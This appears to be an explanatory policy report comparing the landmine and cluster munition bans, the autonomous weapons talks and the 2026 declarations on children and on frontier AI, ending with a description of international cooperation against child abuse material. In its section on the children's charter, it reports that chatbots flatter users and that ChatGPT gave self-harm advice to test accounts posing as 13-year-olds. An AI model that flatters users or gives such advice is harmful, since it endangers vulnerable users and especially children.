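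Open trade in landmines between governments had almost stopped by the late 1990s. The main recent exception is the two transfers to Ukraine that the United States announced in November and December 2024. Iran has also advertised mines for export.

Clearing land has taken far longer than the treaty's drafters expected. Croatia declared itself free of mines only in February 2026, about 31 years after its war. Of the 32 members that still had deadlines to meet in late 2025, 26 had been at work for 20 years or more. In 2014, members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five countries completed clearance in that time. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts the number of antipersonnel mines destroyed during clearance in 2025 at 115,000.

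The casualty figures fell sharply and then rose again.

| Year | People recorded as killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,200 |
| 2013 | About 3,400 |
| 2016 | About 9,000 |
| 2020 | About 7,100 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

These numbers are a poor measure of the treaty's success. They include people hurt by vehicle mines and unexploded shells, and recording has improved in some countries and collapsed in others. New wars account for much of the increase after 2013. Based on the country figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), half of the 2025 total came from Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. Many of the victims in Syria were people returning home after the war.

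Factory-made antipersonnel mines, the weapons the campaign originally set out to abolish, killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Improvised mines, which armed groups build themselves and which the treaty also bans, caused another 2,077 casualties.

### Did the ban change states outside it?

Supporters often argue that the treaty made mines so disreputable that even states outside it gave them up, and there is some evidence for this. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea. China votes for the yearly UN resolution that supports the treaty. Campaigners estimated in 1999 that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines, and later estimates were below 50 million.

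The timing weakens the argument, because the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and had already stopped using them on a large scale. The campaign may have influenced those decisions, but the treaty came too late to do so. Nearly all of the drop in mine stockpiles among countries outside the treaty comes from a lower figure for China, and the earlier figure was a guess.

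American policy has also changed repeatedly. President Trump lifted Obama's limits on landmines in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has increased its use. The mine ban treaty probably made mines more embarrassing to use, which may have been enough to discourage an army with good alternatives. There is little sign that it restrained governments that thought they needed mines to win a war.

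The effect on members is much clearer. They destroyed tens of millions of mines, and many had produced mines or fought wars with them. The treaty's growth also gives some support to Downs and colleagues' argument about starting with eager states. Membership rose from the 122 original signatories to 166 in 2025, and the founders did not have to weaken the text to attract the later members. But the main holdouts of 1997 still have not joined.

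### From landmines to cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller bombs. Many of these fail to explode and afterwards behave much like landmines. In November 2006 the CCW's members again failed to agree on negotiating a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 of them promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December.

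Many of the charities that had campaigned for the landmine ban also campaigned for the cluster munition ban, and governments such as Norway and Austria again took the lead. The new treaty had the same structure as the landmine treaty: a total ban, deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land, help for victims, and yearly reports. The people involved knew from experience that a treaty could enter into force without the great powers.

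The landmine ban made the cluster munition ban more likely by providing a way of negotiating and people who knew how to use it. But the second treaty was also narrow. It did not lead to a general agreement on conventional weapons or persuade the United States, Russia or China to join, and its verification system was no stronger than that of the landmine ban.

The treaty has about 110 members, and they have destroyed all the stocks they declared, some 1.5 million munitions containing nearly 180 million small bombs. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions, citing falling orders and political difficulty in getting sales approved. The United States had just suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia because of civilian deaths in Yemen, so the treaty was at most one of several causes. But the decision shows that stigma can influence a company that sells abroad,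 even when its own government has not joined the treaty. Despite the stigma, the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

#### A weaker agreement that failed

The ban may also have prevented a different agreement. In 2011 the United States and other large producers proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated newer ones. The United States said the protocol would have immediately barred it from using more than two million of its munitions. The proposal failed after about 50 governments, most of them members of the 2008 treaty, opposed it. They feared it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable.

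This is crowding out in an unusual direction, since a strict agreement with few of the main producers displaced a looser one that might have included them. It is uncertain how much difference the looser agreement would have made. American policy already required the armed forces to stop using most cluster munitions by the end of 2018, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017, and a binding protocol might have been harder to abandon.

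### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed how its neighbours saw their defences. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to withdraw.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
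| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments gave much the same reason for leaving: growing military threats from Russia, as The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports. They were concerned that Russia could use a weapon they had given up, and did not argue that mines had become less harmful to civilians. Poland began preparing to lay mines along its eastern borders as soon as it left, according to Counter-IED Report.

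Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. The United States had wanted to avoid this kind of limit in 1997. Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw, but later told the UN it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful and found increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines, though on an unclear scale. The treaty's members have no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and few would want to punish a country that Russia had invaded. Human Rights Watch (2025) did call on governments to condemn both the withdrawals and attempts to suspend the treaty in wartime.

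The damage to the treaty is serious but confined to Russia's neighbours. Of the eight members that bordered Russia at the start of 2025, five have left and Ukraine has suspended its membership, while Norway and Belarus remain. Elsewhere, the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined in 2025 or 2026, bringing membership to 162, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). None of the three faces a threat like the one Finland faces, so their membership cannot replace that of the departed states as evidence that the ban works under pressure.

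The earlier destruction of stocks still slows any return to mine use. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining, and Poland had destroyed nearly all of a similar stock by the time it ratified. Both now have to buy or make new mines before they can lay large minefields. That gives their governments time to reconsider, although it also means new factories. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new production and acquisition among the causes of the 2025 casualties. A similar delay would be harder to achieve for frontier AI. A government that destroys its chips may wait years for replacements, but a copied model costs almost nothing to store and takes little time to put back into use.

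Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on 6 March 2025. The first states to leave both treaties were near a powerful rival that had never joined.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that users often cannot know exactly who or what the weapons will strike. The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest.

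In 2013 the CCW's members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over, and by 2021 its main product was a list of 11 non-binding guiding principles. At that year's review conference, Switzerland spoke for 16 delegations, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, and said the group's latest work had "disappointed us deeply" (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021).

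#### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In late 2023 its disarmament committee passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 164 states in favour by the ICRC's count. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the CCW to move on to negotiating "an instrument". That resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

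The United States had voted for the resolution in 2023. Its vote has since changed, partly because the texts differ. The earlier one mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Still, three years of broad support did not bring the United States, the leading military power, any closer.

The General Assembly majority was also less united than it looked, since an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. During the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is a majority of the UN's members, but 65 fewer than voted for the resolution.

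In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents favoured an international agreement to control AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany, so public opinion was not the obstacle to an agreement, at least in Europe.

#### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in early September 2026 with a text that all 128 members accepted. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. Campaigners objected that it left out weapons designed to strike people directly, and said the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it throughout the final week.

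Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven states, including Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, had wanted a draft within one year. The review conference met in Geneva on 16 November to decide, but Russia blocked its agenda on the first day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the proposal were in dispute. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that was. Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions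 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold's newsletter belongs to an organisation that favours new law on these weapons, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives a similar account of the result.

The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument", because the group can now draft the whole text. But in exchange, the group gave up any assurance that the text would become law, and either Russia or the United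 States can still block it. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia argues that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Both positions have some merit, since the law already forbids deliberate or indiscriminate attacks on civilians, however an army carries them out. Most governments reply that the law was not written with automated targeting in mind. It is hard to apply, for instance, when no person chose the target.

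#### Would an Ottawa process work here?

Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions, and Løvold thinks they will have to. Several of the states and charities involved have done this before. Such a treaty could be finished in a year or two, and the 98 states would be a strong group to start with.

Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than mines, however. An inspector can see whether a depot contains mines, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a human's approval for each strike, and a software update could remove that requirement. Mines had also been killing civilians for decades when the campaign against them began, and many armies thought they were of limited use. Armies are still discovering how useful autonomous weapons are. States near Russia recently withdrew from the mine ban because they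 think they need mines, and states may treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way.

The talks on autonomous weapons concern only one military use of AI, but this narrow subject has not made agreement easy. The leading powers value that use highly.

### What a ban without the leading producers can do

The landmine ban brought benefits without the great powers because each member could reduce the harm on its own. If Mozambique clears a minefield, the people who live there are safer no matter how many mines the United States stockpiles. Most of the harm also came from ordinary armies with cheap weapons, and many of their governments joined the ban.

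Frontier AI differs on both counts. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can build the most capable models, so most states have nothing to give up. If a hundred of those states promised not to train such models, very little training would stop. Their citizens would still be exposed to a dangerous model built elsewhere, because its effects would cross borders. Any treaty members with strong developers would face Finland's problem of keeping a promise that a rival had never made.

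Some AI harms are closer to the landmine case. A group of countries could ban chatbots that encourage children to become dependent on them, and children in those countries would benefit even if the United States and China stayed out. Companies that wanted to sell there would have to change their products, and some might find it cheaper to change them everywhere. A ban on making abuse images with AI would also help, though less reliably, because people can run image generators at home and share the results across borders.

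Outsiders' influence over frontier AI would depend on what they controlled. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Europe is a large market for AI services. States with such assets could refuse to supply or buy from developers that rejected limits, which would put far more pressure on them than stigma does. The landmine campaign had no comparable leverage, since almost any country could make a mine. But using these assets against the United States would be risky for governments that rely on it for defence, and five of the states most worried about their security have just left the landmine treaty, which required them to give up much less.

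## Who signed the 2026 commitments on children and on frontier AI

Governments sign declarations far more readily than treaties, so declarations are an early sign of which states a subject attracts. In 2026 UN bodies, governments and companies signed several texts on children and AI and others on frontier AI, in one case a day apart. If harm to children is an easier place to start, the texts on children should have drawn more signatories than those on frontier AI, or some that did not sign the frontier AI texts.

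### The texts on children

In January, 13 organisations and experts, most of them from the UN, issued the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The co-signatories include the UN children's agency UNICEF, the UN human rights office and the Committee on the Rights of the Child. More than 50 other organisations endorsed the statement. Its recommendations to states and international bodies range from data protection to AI's effects on the environment. No government signed it, so it shows only that the agencies agree with one another.

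Governments became involved through the coalition that began work in Geneva on 7 July (UNICEF, *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) reports that the members are 18 states "from all regions of the world" and several UN agencies, and that France, Spain and Kenya chaired the launch. The coalition asks governments to apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child to AI, but fewer than one in ten of the Convention's parties were founding members, though more may have joined since.

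Guterres proposed the AI Child Safety Pledge at the same UN meeting, but it is not evidence of support until governments accept it, so it does not add to the count of signatures.

The United States did accept one text on children that summer. On 17 June, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) published principles for protecting minors online, described as common to all members. The ministers pledged to work towards a safer online space for children and teenagers while protecting privacy and freedom of expression. The principles cover digital services in general, not just AI.

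#### Two Paris texts on the same day

On 10 November the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation, produced two texts on children that are easy to confuse. One, part of the Geneva coalition's work, is a charter on safer AI for children, which the French president's office published as the *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026). The other, the *Children First Declaration* (Paris Peace Forum, 2026), covers children's health and rights generally. It begins with child deaths, hunger, war and the importance of a child's first thousand days, and mentions unsafe digital environments as one of many dangers.

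The dozens of countries in The National's report, including the United Arab Emirates, probably signed the Children First Declaration, since the charter is mostly promises by companies. If so, those governments endorsed a text in which AI is a minor subject, and their number should not be compared with the handful that signed the Paris text on frontier AI the day before.

OpenAI confirmed that it had signed the charter. On the morning of the ceremony, Loupia (2026) reported in *Chatbots, jouets connectés* that Anthropic was also due to commit to it.

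### Who tests products under the charter

President Macron had raised expectations the day before by saying that AI companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification", with a study of each model before children could use it. This is close to the precertification that child-rights organisations had demanded in July. A press release from Save the Children gave their view that respect for children's rights should be "a condition of doing business, not an optional extra".

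The charter seems to promise less. According to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026), it does not contain the word "certification", and companies test their own products before release, "where relevant". AI produces all of the newspaper's articles, so its account needs some caution, but it quotes the charter's wording and is compatible with the signatories' statements. In *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency announced commitments to ensure that AI tools meant for children are tested and evaluated beforehand, but did not say who would do this. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* describes shared principles and a research programme, but does not mention outside approval before a launch.

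Most likely, companies test their own products and outsiders study the effects on children. The words "where relevant" may also let a company decide that some products need no test. A homework tool made for ten-year-olds would clearly need one, but a general chatbot that many ten-year-olds use might not.

#### Why it matters who tests

A developer testing its chatbot for flattery has some reason to overlook it, because flattery helps to keep customers. Le Courrier de France describes a study of 11 models that took the user's side far more often than people do, even when the user described doing something harmful. Users wanted to come back to a model that agreed with them. An expert report that Macron received on the day of the charter cites a researcher who concluded that companies have an interest in keeping their models flattering.

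The design of the test also matters. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, a problem that a test of short exchanges would miss. One charity set up ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and received advice on self-harm within two minutes and a suicide plan after 65 minutes. The charity didn't need OpenAI's help because the product was already on sale. To run the same test before release, outsiders would need the company's permission or a law that gave them access.

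#### The research programme

The charter's main commitment to outsiders concerns research. One of its three parts deals with independent research. Of its two annexes, one covers the organisation of the research programme and the other covers evaluation methods and the communication of results. OpenAI says that research teams will keep control of their conclusions and that their findings will be made public, including negative and inconclusive ones. This would make it harder for a company to suppress a study it disliked.

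These protections are useful to researchers but do not give them the powers of inspectors. Researchers publish at the end of a study, perhaps long after children have begun to use the product, and nothing in OpenAI's account lets them delay a launch. OpenAI has also promised the coalition's research network $2 million, so a company that signed the charter is helping to pay for research on products like its own. The rules on independence reduce this conflict of interest, and government funding would reduce it further.

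Better research would still help, because officials have been using weak figures. The French presidency's website stated that chatbot use "would reduce cognitive faculties by around 55%". Le Courrier de France traced the figure to a study of 54 adults in Boston who wrote essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The study found that the flow of information between brain regions differed by up to 55% between two groups. It did not measure a loss of ability, and no children took part.

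### The texts on frontier AI

On 21 September, 22 leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and China were not among the first signatories, but the Call remains open to other leaders.

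The signatories want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

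The frontier AI commitment goes well beyond the children's charter on testing, but the leaders who signed it are mostly asking other people to act. When the prime minister of Iceland calls for mandatory tests of frontier models, the burden falls on companies in California. Signing therefore required little of most of these governments, however demanding the wording.

#### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, leaders in Paris agreed on the frontier declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It refers to the September Call as groundwork and is meant to turn similar aims into joint projects. The first of its three main commitments is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and tools. Macron summarised the other priorities as sharing warnings after serious incidents and making developers more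 accountable.

Developers promised outside testing, but Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. If two developers found the same dangerous ability in their models, one could release its model and the other could withhold its model, and both would have kept their promises.

Stanciuc names six countries that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The higher figure of nine heads of state or government may include leaders who added their names later. All six except France had already signed the September Call. Fifteen of the Call's 20 countries, including Germany, Spain and Kenya, are missing from Stanciuc's list, and most of them would be missing even if nine countries had signed.

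Ten companies also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia. The declaration covers less of frontier AI than one might expect from ten companies. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes videos of artificial presenters, so both have more to do with fake images than with the training runs that a frontier treaty would limit. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The United States did not sign either, though its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

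### Where the absent powers and companies went instead

Six weeks earlier, at the end of September, Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord on frontier AI in Washington, together with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four points centre on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball describes the accord as a continuation of American self-regulation, and Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes it similarly.

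A "morally binding" promise has no special status in law. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an audit and never held one might face a complaint in the United States. But no foreign government could demand to see the results. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline gives the accord a firmer timetable than either of the international texts on frontier AI.

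Google also signed the Dumfries House Principles, a British initiative, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. These ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them.

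Google and Meta were thus willing in principle to accept outside scrutiny of frontier AI, and their absence from the Paris Call had more to do with the forum than with the subject. The Paris text refers to the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", while the White House offered self-regulation. The companies may have preferred self-regulation, or may have wanted to please their own government.

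The American and Chinese governments have a separate official dialogue, for which Xiao proposed an agenda. Talks between two countries cannot produce rules for everyone else, but most of the leading developers are in these two. Neither needs a French or UN declaration to negotiate with the other.

### Did the texts on children win more support?

The table leaves out the G7 principles and the Children First Declaration, because neither is mainly about AI.

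| Text (2026) | Who signed or joined | What it asks for | Legally binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies' joint statement, January | 13 organisations and experts, no governments | AI policies that respect children's rights | No | UN committee, through states' reports under the Convention |
| Geneva coalition, July | 18 states, UN agencies, companies and charities | AI that is safe for children | No | A research network studies the effects |
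| Guterres's AI Child Safety Pledge, July | A proposal to all states | Child safety | No | Depends on what states agree |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies, with the US president | Internal controls and independent audits | No | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | No | Independent evaluators, if companies or lawmakers accept the idea |
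| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Common evaluation methods, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | No | Outside testers, without shared limits on risk |
| Paris charter on safer AI for children, November | Companies, including OpenAI | Age-appropriate AI, tests before release "where relevant", support for research | No | Companies test, and independent teams do research |

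The Geneva coalition and the September Call are the most comparable commitments by governments. They came out of international meetings or campaigns within three months of each other, and both were non-binding and open to states from every region. Eighteen states signed the text on children and 20 signed the one on frontier AI. These numbers do not support the idea that governments will readily sign up to protect children from AI but avoid frontier models.

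The comparison is imperfect because joining a coalition may mean attending meetings and contributing staff for years, while a leader can endorse a statement in an afternoon. Some governments may also have cared about children but seen no need for another coalition because of the treaties they already belonged to. The subject could therefore appeal to more governments than the number that joined.

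There is also little sign that the texts on children and the texts on frontier AI drew support from different states. All three states that chaired the coalition's launch also signed a text on frontier AI. Spain and Kenya joined the September Call, and France hosted the Paris Call. The United Arab Emirates signed the September Call and a children's declaration. These four states are therefore not examples of narrow texts bringing in states that refused wider ones. The chairs are the coalition's most active members, however, so they may not represent the other 15.

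The companies' signatures support the case for starting with children even less. OpenAI signed texts on both subjects, and Anthropic, which signed the Paris Call, was expected to sign the charter too. Google and Meta, the most notable American companies missing from the Paris Call, accepted commitments on frontier AI elsewhere. None of these companies needed an agreement on children to engage with frontier AI.

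#### The exception of the United States

The American government's choices are the best evidence that a commitment's subject affects who signs it. In June it accepted the G7's principles on minors, but in the following months it signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call. It had earlier joined two protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child without ratifying the Convention itself, which fits the same pattern.

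But the G7 principles were also less demanding. Ministers promised to "work towards" a safer online space, which the United States could do under its existing laws. The Paris Call would have associated the United States with a common international framework for evaluating the models its own companies build. Separating the effect of the subject from that of the duties would require offering the United States an undemanding text on frontier AI or a demanding one on children.

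In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. It recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised cooperation in understanding the risks, but it imposed no limits on development. The countries that signed it outnumbered those in the children's coalition and included both leading powers, the United States and China. Frontier AI was evidently not too controversial a subject for either country to sign a text that required little of them. The United States has since changed president, however, so it might not sign the same text now.

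#### Duties explain only part of the pattern

If light duties attract signatures, support should fall as texts become more demanding. It fell from 20 countries for the September text to six for the more demanding November one. Only the EU has ratified the most demanding text, the Council of Europe's binding convention.

The fall in November is weaker evidence than it looks. Germany and Spain already apply the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Signing the Paris Call would have added little to either country's obligations, yet neither is on Stanciuc's list. Most of the other missing states have no frontier developers, so they would have had hardly anything to do. These governments may be missing because of the host, the timetable or the guest list.

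The duties imposed on companies are a more convincing explanation for their behaviour. Precertification would affect them directly, since an outside tester could delay a product and show its weaknesses to a regulator. Macron announced precertification on 9 November, but by the next day the charter had apparently become a promise that companies would test their own products. The demand for outside testing seems to have been dropped even though it concerned child safety, the companies' reputations were at stake, and Macron had publicly endorsed it.

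The texts on frontier AI called for independent testing more firmly than the charter did. This difference matters more to the stepping-stone argument than the number of signatures, because the argument relies on such tests carrying over to frontier AI. A government that signed only the charter would learn something about chatbots' effects on children, but its officials would gain no practice in examining unreleased models.

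## What online child-protection cooperation can detect and enforce

Police, hotlines and technology companies were cooperating against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) long before the Paris charter on AI for children. They now handle more than 20 million reports a year. An agreement on children and AI would probably rely on many of the same people and databases.

### Three treaties and AI-made images

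The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, requires its parties to outlaw certain computer crimes, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence and help with each other's investigations. One of these crimes concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the treaty defines to include realistic images of a child, so prosecutors need not prove that a real child was involved. The Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention of 2007 covers sexual crimes against children more generally and also requires parties to prevent abuse and protect victims. Countries outside Europe can join both treaties. By June 2026 the Budapest Convention had 82 parties and the Lanzarote Convention had 48, according to the Council of Europe's *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026).

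Both texts are older than today's image generators. On 2 June 2026 the committees that oversee them confirmed that both cover AI-made images, including images of children who do not exist. The Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026) also states that the parties "may consider" holding companies accountable if their tools let people make such images and lack adequate safeguards. That would come close to regulating AI products, but it is only a suggestion.

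States can also opt out of some of these rules. The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Convention)* (2001) lets a party decline to apply its rule on realistic images, and the Lanzarote Convention allows a similar exception for making or possessing images of a non-existent child. The United States applies the Cybercrime Convention's rule only as far as its Constitution allows. In 2002 its Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, although American obscenity law still covers many of them. The committees asked parties to review their opt-outs because AI images have become so realistic. The Council of Europe's *Technology-facilitated child sexual abuse* says parties need no new national law to prosecute these cases. That is true of a country whose criminal code already covers realistic images, but a country that opted out might have to change its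 code first.

The third treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, began as a Russian initiative, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that it has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. China and Russia have signed it, but the United States has not.

The UN text, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires parties to make it a crime to produce, share, seek out or possess CSAM online. But a party may limit the crime to material that shows "an existing person". It would then still have to prosecute someone who used AI to make a nude image of a real classmate, but not someone who generated abuse material showing an imaginary child. According to the *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (UN Office on Drugs and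 Crime, 2024), the chair of the negotiations wrote this option into the article because letting states make reservations instead might have led to more exceptions.

Differences like this can obstruct police in other countries. The chair's notes give the example of a country that sets the age limit for CSAM at 16. Websites there could lawfully show sexual images of 17-year-olds to viewers worldwide, and the country would have no duty to help foreign investigators. The negotiators therefore set the limit at 18 for every country. A country that excludes images of imaginary children could likewise become a haven for AI-made images.

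Qatar, one of the three states that have ratified the convention, rejected the articles on CSAM, grooming and intimate images altogether, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. It cited Islamic law, national legislation and social values. Qatar may well punish the same conduct under its own laws, but the other parties cannot hold it to these articles.

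| Treaty | Members | United States | China | Russia | Images of imaginary children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | 82 parties | Party | No | No | Covered, but states may opt out |
| Lanzarote Convention (2007) | 48 parties | No | No | Party | Covered, but states may opt out of the rules on making and possessing them |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | 3 ratifications, not in force | No | Signed | Signed | Each state decides |

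None of the three includes both the United States and China, although both countries belong to the UN's optional protocol on the sexual exploitation of children.

China has proposed a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention with offences that include deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, "historical content" and the criminal use of AI, and would allow more electronic surveillance (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the law before adding any crimes. Governments will take up the question in January 2027. The convention could therefore expand, but to control speech rather than AI developers.

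### From an upload to the police

Day-to-day cooperation depends less on these treaties than on an American law that requires US companies to report CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking when they become aware of them. The law does not require companies to search for these crimes. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, has run since 1998.

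Suppose a man in Spain uploads an old abuse video to an American cloud service. The company's software recognises the file, and the company sends NCMEC a report with the video, the man's account details and his internet address. NCMEC's system checks whether its analysts have seen the video before. If they have not, an analyst labels it with the type of abuse and the child's estimated age to help police decide which cases are most urgent. Because the internet address is Spanish, NCMEC passes the report to Spanish police through a secure online tool. The police can then identify the man, search his home and find out whether he has access to children.

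According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 77% of the year's reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol passes reports on to some countries that have no direct link to NCMEC. In 2025 NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC also asks companies to take down images and videos. It sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and the material came down in an average of 2.6 days. It cannot order a removal, so its staff track each case and keep sending notices until the company deals with it.

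The system relies heavily on a few companies. More than 2,000 have registered to send reports, but only about 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. More than a tenth of the industry's reports contained too little information to show where the crime took place. NCMEC warns companies that send poor reports and publishes the names of the worst, which in 2025 included Amazon's AI division, Zoom, Grindr and xAI. By early 2026, all of these except Zoom had made significant improvements, in Amazon's case after critical press coverage, which suggests that publicity can change how a company reports.

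#### Hotlines and Interpol's database

Members of the public can report what they find to a national hotline. The international association INHOPE connects 57 of these hotlines, according to Amazon. If an analyst in Ireland traces an illegal image to a Dutch server, the Irish hotline sends the details to the Dutch one, which alerts the local police and asks the host to remove the image. No government has to make a formal request to another. INHOPE processed nearly 4.8 million reports in 2025, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. That figure should not be added to NCMEC's, because NCMEC is a member of INHOPE and the same image can reach several organisations.

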